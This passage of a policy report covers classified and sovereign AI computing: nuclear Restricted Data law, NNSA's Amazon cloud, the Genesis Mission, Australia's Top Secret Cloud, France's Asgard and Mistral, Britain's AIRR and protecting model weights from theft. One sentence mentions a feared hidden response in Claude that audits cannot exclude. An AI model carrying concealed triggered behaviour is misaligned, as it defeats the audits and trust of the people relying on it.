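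If the laboratory trained o3 further on its test records, the altered weights could reveal nuclear secrets, so OpenAI could not take them back. The weights would also still contain OpenAI's work, so the laboratory could not freely share them. Vox calls the old test records training data for AI but does not report that anyone trained o3 on them. With an open-weight model, the laboratory would have only its own secrets to protect.

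Retrieval avoids it as well, and the laboratory already uses it for classified documents. In its spring magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot on its classified network that searches more than two million documents. Staff had calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of weapons papers. Software now reads the scanned pages, and language models summarise them and extract keywords, which experts can review. When a researcher asks a question, Terrier returns results from the documents themselves. One of the main obstacles was making sure that each user had the clearance and the need to know for particular files. The magazine reports that the team overcame this obstacle but does not explain how.

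### Restricted Data

Most American secrets are secret because an official classified them under the 2009 White House order. Nuclear weapons information has its own law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers data about:

- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
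- the use of that material to produce energy.

The government can remove information from the category, and it has released most of what civilian power stations need. The rest has no automatic expiry date, whereas many other secrets become public after 25 years unless an exemption applies. The physics of a 1950s bomb still works, so age alone does not make the information harmless.

Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because information that fits the definition belongs to the category as soon as somebody produces it, before any official has looked at it. In 1979, the government relied on the act to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had no access to secret files. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled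 how far the law applies to private work. As the act is worded, an AI model that worked out a detail of weapon design from published physics would produce Restricted Data, even on an ordinary commercial server.

The Restricted Data category describes the subject of the information, and the usual levels still describe the harm from disclosure. "Secret/Restricted Data" is nuclear information in this category at the Secret level. Energy Department employees and contractors need a Q clearance to see it. The department's lower clearance, L, lets them see ordinary Secret information but Restricted Data only at the Confidential level. A computer system that holds both kinds of Secret information must therefore distinguish users who may read both from those who may read only the ordinary kind, and approval for ordinary Secret work does not show that it can.

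### Nuclear weapons data in Amazon's cloud

Amazon's classified regions had served other agencies for years before the nuclear weapons complex got its own cloud in June 2026. NNSA announced on 30 June that its environment with Amazon was the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for Secret/Restricted Data. The phrase suggests that the approval covers the whole organisation, whereas earlier ones might have covered a single site or project. A spokesperson told FedScoop that this type of classified data is unique to the agency's mission, which helps to explain why NNSA could not rely on the Pentagon's approvals alone.

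The agency's laboratories design weapons, and its factories across the country make the parts. A shared cloud lets a designer in New Mexico and an engineer at a distant plant use the same tools and work from the same digital design. The agency plans to use the cloud for product development, simulation and data analysis, and for its first projects under the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's wider AI programme.

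Here the government entrusts its nuclear data to a company's infrastructure, whereas on Venado OpenAI entrusts its weights to a government machine. The agency depends on Amazon's cleared staff and on whoever holds the encryption keys. The announcement does not identify the key holder or the AI models and chips in the new environment. Connecting the sites also changes the risk. A spy at one isolated plant could reach only that plant's files, but in a shared system, internal barriers between projects have to block access to the other sites' files.

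### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The order directs the energy secretary to build the American Science and Security Platform, a system linking the national laboratories' supercomputers with commercial clouds, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train models on federal data and to have AI agents test hypotheses and run experiments. The declared aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

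All 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories take part in the Genesis Mission, led by Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. insideHPC's *DOE Launches HPC-AI-Quantum ‘Genesis Mission’ Research Platform* (2025) lists Google, Anthropic and Nvidia among the first company partners. Anthropic joined about three months before the president told federal agencies to stop using its products.

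The order's security provisions mostly require the department to apply existing rules for classification, supply chains and computer networks. Outside partners must meet uniform standards for data access and cybersecurity, and comply with export controls. The department must also vet and authorise everyone who seeks access to the platform. For companies' models, the order calls for standard model-sharing agreements and policies on trade secrets. It sets no technical standard for protecting weights, so the agreements that the department negotiates with each partner will have to address the problem that OpenAI and Los Alamos faced on Venado.

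The Genesis Mission's funding is hard to total because the published figures count different things. Vox called Genesis a $320 million initiative. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) put the programme at $5 billion. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page the department keeps updating, lists a July 2026 announcement of more than $800 million in commitments from partners. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that the department announced another $159 million for larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers in October.

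The order provides no money and makes its tasks subject to congressional appropriations. Gil told Axios that the programme needs more research funding and a bipartisan law to last (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he also disputed reports that his office is diverting money from other research.

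In the Genesis Mission's first year, the department did more to choose projects than to show results. The order called for at least 20 national challenges, and the department published 26 in February 2026, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). By June, the department had received more than 5,000 proposals. By October, it had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

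The order gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. Early in the year, FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reported that Gil's teams expected to meet their deadlines. By December, AI agents were at work across the national laboratories and the department was still building towards a broader network, according to Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*. The order also requires a yearly report to the president on the platform's status and scientific results, but does not require anyone to publish it.

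### Open science and weapons work in one programme

Genesis covers university projects on fusion as well as the reliability of nuclear warheads. In slides for a workshop with industry, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) listed the safety and reliability of the stockpile among the programme's "Lighthouse Challenges", large problems that need large teams. Within the department, Gil brings in universities and companies. Brandon Williams, the administrator of the NNSA, told FedScoop that his part is "to run the dark side of that", meaning the classified AI that the NNSA develops.

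Soon after the order, NNSA invited companies and universities to describe how they could build and run AI on classified systems, with replies due in January 2026. In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its engineers had designed with AI and supercomputers and made partly by 3D printing. The agency says these methods saved time and money.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, describes a "federated" platform, in which the laboratories connect their systems without merging them. The platform is meant to work in open, restricted and classified environments, with separate protection for data and models at each classification level. The same software can then run in all three environments.

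An example of the middle environment is the chatbot that Sandia gave its employees in May 2024 for sensitive but unclassified questions (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025). Microsoft, which supplied the technology, describes the chatbot as a private service using OpenAI's models. Weapons laboratory staff therefore had access to such models for unclassified work a year before o3 reached Los Alamos.

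Supercomputers are harder to divide between classified and unclassified work than software is, because a large machine normally serves only one at a time. When Los Alamos moved Venado to the classified network in 2025, several scientific projects lost access to it and their scientists lost time. According to Vox, this was a major reason for two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which the laboratory planned to start in summer 2026. Mission is for weapons research and Vision is for open science, so the laboratory is buying a second machine to keep the two kinds of work separate.

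Using separate machines for classified and open work cannot settle every question about which work belongs where. The 13 Genesis projects that Los Alamos and Sandia lead include work on fusion energy and nuclear fuel, and both subjects border on Restricted Data. An AI agent on an open system could combine published results into information that the Atomic Energy Act treats as classified from the moment it is created. A person with the right clearance would have to recognise it, and by then it might already be in the system's logs, where uncleared colleagues could read it.

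## Australia's top secret cloud and France's classified defence supercomputer

American agencies can buy computing for secret AI work from companies that are subject to American law. Australia and France have no cloud company on Amazon's scale, so each had to decide how much to depend on a foreign one. In July 2024, Australia announced that Amazon would build and run a cloud for its most secret work. That October, France ordered a supercomputer for its armed forces ministry. Both governments call their systems "sovereign", although a foreign company's subsidiary will run Australia's cloud and France's supercomputer uses foreign chips.

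### Amazon's Top Secret Cloud

Andrew Shearer, then Australia's director-general of national intelligence, announced the plan in 2023, according to TechSpot. He stressed interoperability, the ability of different countries' systems to work together. Brookes reports in *AWS to build govt's $2bn Top Secret cloud* that Amazon's main rival had withdrawn in 2022. This left the government with fewer suppliers to choose from and presumably weakened its bargaining position.

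The Australian government will spend at least A$2 billion (about US$1.35 billion) over ten years on a general cloud service to store, share and analyse Top Secret data, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's release, *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. The release lists AI among the technologies the cloud will make available but gives no figure for AI chips. Greene (2024) reported in *Amazon wins contract to store 'top secret' Australian military intelligence* that a local Amazon subsidiary would run three data centres at secret locations and that the service was due to operate by 2027.

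The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is Amazon's partner in the agreement and will be one of the main users. Tech Monitor reports that ASD will move its intelligence data to the cloud and use AI to analyse intercepts and reports. ASD also authorises Australia's TOP SECRET systems, so it will decide whether the cloud it needs is safe enough to use. A separate agency, the Office of National Intelligence, sponsors the project for the whole intelligence community. According to its *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud*, ten agencies will share material through the cloud.

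The government expects the cloud to create up to 2,000 local jobs, a figure that seems to include jobs at the Australian businesses that help to design and build it. The prime minister's release does not specify how many people will run the cloud or what clearances they will need. Australia normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so Amazon probably can't send engineers from Seattle to work on the machines without a waiver.

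Interoperability with the United States will increase, according to the release, which does not name Britain but quotes Shearer referring to Australia's "most important international intelligence partners". The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that GCHQ had arranged for Amazon to host classified material for Britain's intelligence agencies, so all three countries may end up using similar Amazon software. An analysis tool written for one country's cloud should then run on another's with few changes. Using the same supplier does not connect the networks, so sharing a report between them still requires an agreement on who may read it and, normally, a cross-domain solution.

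The data centres are at secret sites and little information about progress in 2026 is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the project will meet its 2027 date. ASD has also been buying more of Amazon's ordinary cloud services. iTnews' *ASD signs $70 million AWS cloud contract* describes a three-year agreement worth eleven times the agency's previous 13 contracts with Amazon combined.

### Asgard and the agency behind it

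France created its defence AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024 and placed it directly under the armed forces minister. The agency builds some AI systems itself and buys others. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, previously worked at Google DeepMind. He told deputies that AMIAD had 105 staff at its main site in Bruz, near Rennes, and was aiming for 300 experts in 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). The ministry had long contracted out its digital work, and Rondepierre wanted it to have enough in-house expertise to carry on alone, for instance if companies stopped releasing open models.

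AMIAD's largest machine is Asgard, whose name is an acronym for a "sovereign architecture" for generating AI. The Ministère des Armées (2024) awarded the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, and Orange, the French telecoms company. France has its own supercomputer maker, Bull, which then belonged to the French group Atos. Ten days earlier, a deputy had listed the impending award among his concerns at the minister's budget hearing, according to Theatrum Belli's *Audition du ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2024).

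Asgard is at Mont-Valérien, a military site in Suresnes, just west of Paris. It has no internet connection, and only French citizens cleared for defence secrets may maintain it. The ministry calls it the most powerful classified computer for AI in Europe. AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* dates Asgard's inauguration to September 2025, eleven months after the contract was announced. Australia's cloud will take at least twice as long, though one supercomputer at an existing military site is a much smaller project than three new data centres.

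The armed forces share Asgard with French defence companies, which need somewhere to train models on secret recordings that they cannot put on their own servers. *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*, an article in the trade publication Army Recognition, predicts that the machine will be used to train systems that recognise targets in images, identify radar emissions and detect drones. These uses are plausible, but the article is largely the writer's own analysis and does not describe completed projects.

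The best-known AI supplier to the French forces is Mistral AI, a Paris company whose models compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Ministère des Armées announced a first agreement between AMIAD and Mistral in March 2025. A three-year framework contract followed in December, covering the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which designs France's nuclear warheads. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* notes that the ministry did not disclose the contract's value.

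Marchandon (2026), in *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reported that Mistral's tools would run on France's own infrastructure. That could include Asgard, but neither the ministry nor Mistral appears to have confirmed publicly which models are on the machine. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, reported that by October 2026 the forces were using Mistral's models to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and help with work on Pendragon, a planned combat unit of robots. Drafting contracts should not require Asgard, Europe's most powerful classified AI computer. Génial, the ministry's chatbot for all its staff, also predates Asgard, so at least some of the ministry's AI first ran on other machines.

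The ministry's announcement does not give Asgard's price or number of chips. ANOCR's *Audition de la MINARM* (2025), notes from the minister's hearing on the 2026 budget, records a wider defence AI budget of €400 million, up by a third. That money also has to pay for software, robots and much else besides computing.

Rondepierre said in January 2025 that retraining a large language model for defence in a reasonable time would occupy the whole of "the current computer". Asgard had not yet been delivered, and he may have meant either the machine on order or an older one. He also warned that the machine the ministry was then buying would be obsolete within a few years.

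Access to data was another constraint. Rondepierre told the deputies that the ministry still managed secrets much as it had managed paper documents locked in safes. Intelligence, equipment records and logistics data sat in separate systems with different classifications, and a useful model might need all of them. His main task for 2025 was to find a technical way to combine them. Owning the computer does not resolve this conflict between training models on combined data and limiting access to people who need to know, which American agencies also face.

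### Four tests of sovereignty

"Sovereign" can refer to the location of a machine, the nationality of its staff or the origin of its parts. Four questions distinguish these meanings.

| Question | Australia's Top Secret Cloud | France's Asgard |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machine? | Apparently Amazon | The French state |
| Whose law reaches the operator? | Australian law, and American law through the parent company | French law |
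| Who can switch it off or withhold updates? | Amazon, subject to its contract and Australian law | The ministry controls the switch; American suppliers can withhold parts and updates |
| Who made the chips? | Not disclosed, but probably American companies | Almost certainly Nvidia |

Amazon will probably own the computers, judging by its usual practice and by reports that its subsidiary will run the sites, but Australia has not published the contract. Ownership matters most in a dispute. A government that owns its computers can keep using them after dismissing the supplier, while one that rents them needs a contract that lets it take over the buildings, machines and software licences. It also needs people who know how to run them, most of whom would be Amazon employees.

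An outsider cannot switch off an isolated computer remotely, whoever owns it. A supplier could still withhold updates and spare parts, which would do harm more slowly. Without updates, engineers cannot fix newly discovered flaws, although the air gap makes those flaws harder for an attacker to reach. Without spare parts, they have to shut down some chips to repair others. Australia would be affected sooner because it depends on Amazon for the cloud software and daily operation as well as the hardware. France has its own cleared staff on site and could probably keep Asgard running for most of its useful life.

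Both countries depend on foreign suppliers for chips. Rondepierre told the deputies that Nvidia had a near-monopoly on graphics processors and that the ministry was obliged to buy them through its partners. Theatrum Belli's *Les dépendances militaires de la France vis-à-vis de l’étranger*, which summarises a parliamentary report, reports that ten suppliers, all foreign, receive 85 per cent of the French forces' spending on information technology. Even France's nuclear weapons programme relies on Nvidia. insideHPC's *Eviden Delivers 104 PFLOPS Nvidia-Powered EXA1 HE Supercomputer for CEA* (2024) describes a French-built machine for simulating warheads that uses the same kind of Nvidia superchip as Venado at Los Alamos.

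The US government can restrict exports of these chips, so Australia and France depend on its decisions for access to them. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The rule exempted Australia, France and other close allies, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

Kelly (2026) reports in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* that France has since taken Bull back into state ownership. The next classified machine could therefore have a French builder, though its chips would still be foreign for now. Leroy (2026), in *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l’IA de demain*, describes an €80 million modernisation of Bull's factory in Angers, which will build AI servers around Nvidia's latest processors.

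France does better on models, because the ministry can keep Mistral's weights on its own computers and Mistral answers to French law. Rondepierre said that AMIAD audits models and other products from outside to learn "precisely" what is in them. That claim is too strong for language models, since no audit can yet rule out the kind of hidden response that the Pentagon feared in Claude.

### The CLOUD Act and the suppliers' reply

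The usual legal objection to American cloud companies is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Under the act, a communications or cloud company within American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid warrant or other legal order, wherever it stores the data. Critics reason that an American parent controls its foreign subsidiary, so an American court can order the parent to produce what the subsidiary holds. If local law forbids this, the company has to break one country's law or the other's. Army Recognition cites American cloud and data laws as one reason for France to prefer Mistral.

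Amazon and other suppliers reply that the act serves criminal investigations and does not give the American government free access to their servers. Investigators need a warrant from a judge to obtain the contents of files, and the company can challenge it. Amazon also states that since 2020, when it began publishing the figure, no request has led it to give the government any content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. Customers can encrypt their files and keep the keys, so that the company can hand over only unreadable data. The suppliers add that the act also applies to European companies that do enough business in the United States.

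This reply is accurate but incomplete, because a good record does not guarantee future protection. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, and that it had never happened. Encryption also protects data less well when it is used for AI than when it is stored, unless the supplier offers confidential computing and the customer controls the keys and trusts the chips.

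The objection is much weaker for Australia's Top Secret Cloud than for an ordinary commercial service. If the system is isolated, nobody at Amazon's headquarters can copy a file from it. The parent company would have to tell cleared staff in Australia to remove Top Secret material, and they would commit a serious crime by obeying. Australia's agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act, in force since January 2024, also gives Amazon a specific ground for asking an American court to cancel an order that conflicts with Australian law. The United States already receives much of Australia's intelligence through their alliance, so a criminal warrant would be an unlikely way to seek more.

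The act has little reach over Asgard, because HPE supplied the machine but has no connection to it, and Mistral cannot see the questions that staff put to a model on the ministry's own computers. French politicians' wider complaint is about the state's other systems that run on American software. In July 2026, a parliamentary inquiry described the country as digitally "vassalised", according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*.

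### Scale against independence

Australia gains mainly from work that Amazon does for a much larger customer, the American government. Amazon may spend $50 billion on computing for that government, about 37 times the minimum that Australia has committed to its own cloud. Australia can benefit from the software, security designs and experience that Amazon's American work funds, though it will not get the capacity itself. Its agencies can add capacity without designing a new machine each time, and can work more easily with the United States, the ally whose intelligence they use most.

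The arrangement makes Australia dependent on an American company, and that dependence will grow with use. Once ten agencies have moved their files and rewritten their software for Amazon's cloud, leaving it would take years, which will give Amazon leverage when the contract comes up for renewal. A dispute between the Australian and American governments would be less likely but more dangerous. Australia already relies on American combat aircraft and satellites and plans to buy American submarines, so its government may regard one more dependence on the same ally as a small addition to the risk. That reasoning is sound only as long as the alliance holds. If it failed, Australia would lose its secret computing as well as the American military systems it relies on.

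If Washington cut off supplies, Asgard would keep running, and the ministry would have a few years to find replacements before the machine became obsolete. In exchange for this protection, France accepts less capacity and a narrower choice of models. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, observes that France favours Mistral's models over foreign ones for defence. American companies make the most capable models, so French analysts probably lose some performance. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones* reports that a group of senators judged the country's progress in military AI insufficient even with Asgard in service.

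Independence also means France has more work to do to cooperate with its allies. An international centre for defence AI is due to open in Rennes in summer 2027, where France and several allies will develop and test military systems that can work together, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026). Australia expects its supplier to provide some of this compatibility.

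Other American allies are now making the same choice. Japan's defence ministry reportedly plans to start moving classified data from its own isolated systems to American companies' clouds in the 2027 fiscal year, and Lowy Institute's *What Japan can learn from Australia’s cloud sovereignty lead* treats Australia as the model to study. Intelligence Online's *AWS met toutes ses forces dans la bataille du cloud secret d'Ottawa* (2026) reports that Amazon is recruiting consultants with contacts in Canada's security agencies to help win secret cloud contracts there. Canada has to weigh Amazon's offer during an open dispute with the United States, and Australia's arrangement assumes that such disputes will not happen.

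## Public research computers with open and secure sides

Asgard and Australia's Top Secret Cloud are for people with security clearances. Governments also pay for supercomputers that hundreds of research groups share. Some of the work intended for these machines is sensitive, such as training on patients' scans or testing whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. Britain runs this work alongside ordinary science on its AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers open to universities, companies and public bodies. The United States has piloted a National AI Research Resource with one part for open research and another for sensitive data.

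### The machines in Bristol and Cambridge

According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, AIRR's first phase had £250 million of public money and concentrated on two supercomputers. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives their sizes. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, the same type that Los Alamos has in Venado. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel graphics processors. Isambard-AI ranked 11th in the world in November 2025 and 15th a year later, as newer machines overtook it.

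Dawn supported more than 350 research projects free of charge, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. Cambridge has since replaced it with Zenith, a machine built with AMD and Dell that entered service in August 2026 with 72 nodes, or servers. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith quickstart* lists three groups that share the nodes: AIRR's users, users of a separate national programme, and the university's own researchers.

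In July 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets a target of 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, up from 21 in 2025, nearly all of which came from Isambard-AI. One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second. The "AI" means that the calculations use low-precision arithmetic, which is adequate for AI models but not for most physics simulations, so these figures can't be compared with the usual supercomputer rankings.

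Some of the growth will come from renting cloud capacity, for which UKRI (UK Research and Innovation), the main public funder of research, lists up to £250 million. Ministers also announced a £750 million national AI supercomputer in June 2026. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, it will join AIRR when it is deployed in 2030. That is also the target year, so a delay of a few months could make the government miss its goal.

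### Who gets time, and who can take it away

DSIT divided AIRR's capacity into three tracks. The first, general use, covers short projects by academics, companies and public bodies. The second is for scientific missions chosen by the government, including fusion, medical research and quantum technology. The third is reserved for two government bodies: the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests public money in British AI companies and gives them computing time. DSIT did not publish the size of either body's share, and each body decides how to use its own.

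| Track | Who uses it | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|
| General use | Academics, companies, public bodies | UKRI |
| Scientific missions | Mostly larger research projects | Fellow applicants score them; UKRI and the business department decide |
| AI Security Institute | Its own researchers | The institute |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups it supports | Sovereign AI |

The UK government's *AI open access call* of 2026 shows how the scientific track works. It offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, where a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Projects could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. The largest award would run about 320 chips continuously for six months. Each applicant had to review up to five rival proposals. Officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery when strong proposals requested more hours than remained.

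A secret project could hardly go through this process, because competitors would read the proposal. This is a practical reason for AISI to have its own track, in addition to the number of hours it needs. Its tests can be sensitive, because questions that reveal whether a model understands how to make a pathogen more dangerous are also useful to someone trying to do it.

In the roadmap, DSIT also wanted to be able to turn AIRR quickly to urgent needs, "including public health threats and security scenarios". The 2026 call includes this in its terms for users, which let UKRI and the business department pause anyone's access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. Neither document defines an urgent requirement or names the official who declares one. The bodies that award the time hold this power, so a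 security agency that needed the machine would presumably have to ask them.

A pause need not destroy a project's work, because researchers training a model normally save its state every few hours and can restart from the last copy. But they lose time, which matters to a six-month project and to a doctoral student whose funding is about to end.

### Sovereignty and the change of government

The roadmap defines sovereignty as "the ability to act independently and effectively where it matters most". DSIT said this meant being able to direct computing to national priorities, protect sensitive data and support British research and public services on the country's own terms. It expressly said the aim was not isolation or self-sufficiency. In practice, it wanted capacity physically in Britain, "not just capacity rented from abroad".

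By this definition, Isambard-AI is sovereign even though its chips are American. A minister told UK Parliament (2026) in June that officials choose suppliers on value for money, security and performance, not nationality. As with France's Asgard, the policy gives Britain control over the machine but not over the supply of chips for the next one. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School, argues that infrastructure spending should reduce strategic dependencies and that partnerships should build domestic capacity as well as provide access to technology.

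Supporters of the programme worry more about foreign models than foreign chips. *UK Sovereign AI*, a guest article on the website of Isambard's operator, the University of Bristol, describes British firms losing a frontier model overnight because of a decision in another country. A British computer helps only if someone in Britain has a comparable model to run on it. An open-weight model would be enough for many purposes, and several start-ups are using Isambard-AI to train their own models.

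Another Labour government took over from Keir Starmer's in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. It moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, which works directly for the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Science went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and Computer Weekly reports that responsibility for UKRI went with it. Another department therefore now oversees the resource in which AISI has a reserved share. The Institute for Government, a think tank, considered DSIT a rare example of a well-planned department because it brought related policies together.

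The new government has kept most of the arrangement. BIST and UKRI were still awarding time on Isambard-AI in September, under terms that include the right to pause users. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also served under Starmer, and in April he had restated the twentyfold target in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). The new government does not seem to have dropped or clearly renewed that target, and the roadmap remains on the government's website, labelled as a paper from the Starmer government.

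### The American pilot

The United States planned from the beginning to separate open and sensitive work. Under a law that took effect in January 2021, the National Science Foundation (NSF) helped set up a task force on a shared national resource for AI. In 2023, the task force recommended that the resource have two zones, one for open research and one for legally protected data, such as health records. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years.

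Congress did not provide that sum, so NSF started a pilot in January 2024 with computers, data and software that other agencies and companies contributed. NSF led the open part, where researchers applied for time on university supercomputers, national laboratory machines and commercial clouds. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department led the secure part.

By mid-2025, NSF reported that the pilot had served more than 400 research teams. NSF does not appear to have published a separate figure for the secure part, which probably served far fewer, since each project on protected data needs the data holder's permission as well as an allocation of computer time. Security was also less strict than at Los Alamos. The secure part was for sensitive but unclassified data, which researchers could see without a clearance.

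At the start of 2026 the resource still had no permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, lists the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would formally establish it. The committee approved the bill in 2024, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured building on the pilot, and NSF then announced an operations centre to run a longer-lasting version. The Energy Department, one of the secure part's two leaders, also has its own much larger project, the Genesis Mission.

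### Inside a trusted research environment

Both countries protect sensitive research data with a method that British health researchers call a trusted research environment, also known as a "secure data environment" or "data enclave". Researchers work on the data where they are held, instead of receiving a copy as they normally would. For example, a university team training a model to detect early heart failure in hospital scans would work on the scans inside the environment.

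1. Each team member proves their identity, takes training in handling confidential data and signs an agreement. Their university signs too, so that it shares the blame for a breach.
2. A committee, often with patients or other members of the public on it, decides whether the project is lawful and useful. Its approval covers this question only, and the team must apply again to study strokes.
3. The environment's staff prepare an extract with the scans and records that the project needs. They remove names, addresses and patient numbers, and may replace dates of birth with ages.
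4. The team logs in to a remote desktop and works on the data there. Members can see the records and run programs on them but cannot download them, paste them into an email or open an ordinary web page.
5. When the team wants to take a result away, it submits the file to a checker. A table showing that two men in their thirties in a small town have a rare heart condition could identify them, so the checker might ask the team to merge it into a larger group. Many environments refuse any count below a set threshold, such as ten.
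6. Staff keep logs of who did what, and can suspend a user or a whole university.

British statisticians summarise these checks as the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. The checks support one another. Removing names does not make a record anonymous, because someone who knows that a neighbour had a heart operation on a certain day might still recognise his record. The agreement forbids researchers to try to identify anyone, and the output check makes it harder for them to take out what they find.

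AI makes the fifth step much harder. The heart project's model may have memorised unusual patients, and a checker cannot detect this by reading its weights as they would a table. Before releasing the model, the checker can have someone attack it, for instance by testing whether it is suspiciously confident about scans from its training set. A stricter alternative is to keep the model on the secure side and let hospitals send it new scans to assess, but this makes the model harder for other researchers to examine or improve.

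This matters for AIRR because health research is one of its main uses. In King's College London's *AI Centre to harness newly-launched Supercomputer's power to drive AI healthcare innovation* (2026), a centre led by the college and a London hospital trust announced it would work with Cambridge and other trusts on Zenith. DSIT also wanted its planned network of National Supercomputing Centres, beginning with Edinburgh, to offer trusted research environments. A large model needs far more chips than most existing environments have, so hospitals must either apply the same controls on the supercomputer or go without its speed.

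### Why the same controls would not keep a state from stealing weights

A trusted research environment deals mainly with researchers who are curious, careless or in a hurry. Almost all of them are honest, and the others risk losing their access, their jobs and perhaps their liberty. An intelligence officer working from abroad faces none of these risks, and someone who joins a research team on behalf of a foreign intelligence service may accept them.

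The way users connect is also too exposed. Researchers normally log in over the internet from university offices or from home, so an attacker can begin with a stolen password or a flaw in the remote-desktop software. Open supercomputers have the same weakness. In May 2020, intruders got into ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, in Edinburgh, and into academic machines across Europe, often using credentials stolen from legitimate users. ARCHER's operators closed it to users for more than a week and made everyone replace their passwords and keys. At some of the European sites, the intruders seem to have wanted only to mine cryptocurrency.

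The output check would catch a clumsy theft, since a two-terabyte file of weights looks nothing like a table of results. A capable attacker would avoid the check and target the storage system, the backups or the account of an administrator who can read every project's files. Trusted research environments defend these too, but their designers did not have to plan for an attacker who would spend years and millions of pounds getting past the defences.

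Medical data also lose some of their value to a thief when staff remove names and limit each project to an extract. Model weights contain nothing comparable to a name that staff could remove and still have a useful model. Britain has started a separate research programme to find ways of protecting weights from capable states, using controls well beyond those in a hospital data service.

Some of the models on Isambard-AI may be worth stealing. *AI safety and sovereignty*, a commentary by the law firm DWF, reports that the British company Cosine is using the machine to develop Lumen Sovereign, which DWF says is positioned as the country's first sovereign frontier model. It is unlikely to match the best American models, but a competitor could still save money by copying it. If British agencies came to depend on it, an enemy would also have reason to tamper with it. Britain's most secret computing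 is done elsewhere. The map of public research computing in the roadmap includes the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston, which designs the country's nuclear warheads but is not part of AIRR.

### Hours and trust

When the machine is full, university groups can't use the hours that officials reserve for AISI or a start-up. Until recently this mattered little. London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR's early phase for the government, found enough capacity to meet demand. Salmon reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects in that phase and that about two-fifths of users credited the resource with a new innovation, product or service. But the evaluators surveyed people who had been given time, so their results provide little evidence about anyone the reservations might crowd out.

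The slack is disappearing. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours. If all of Isambard-AI's chips ran without a break for a year, they would supply about 48 million:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU hours.

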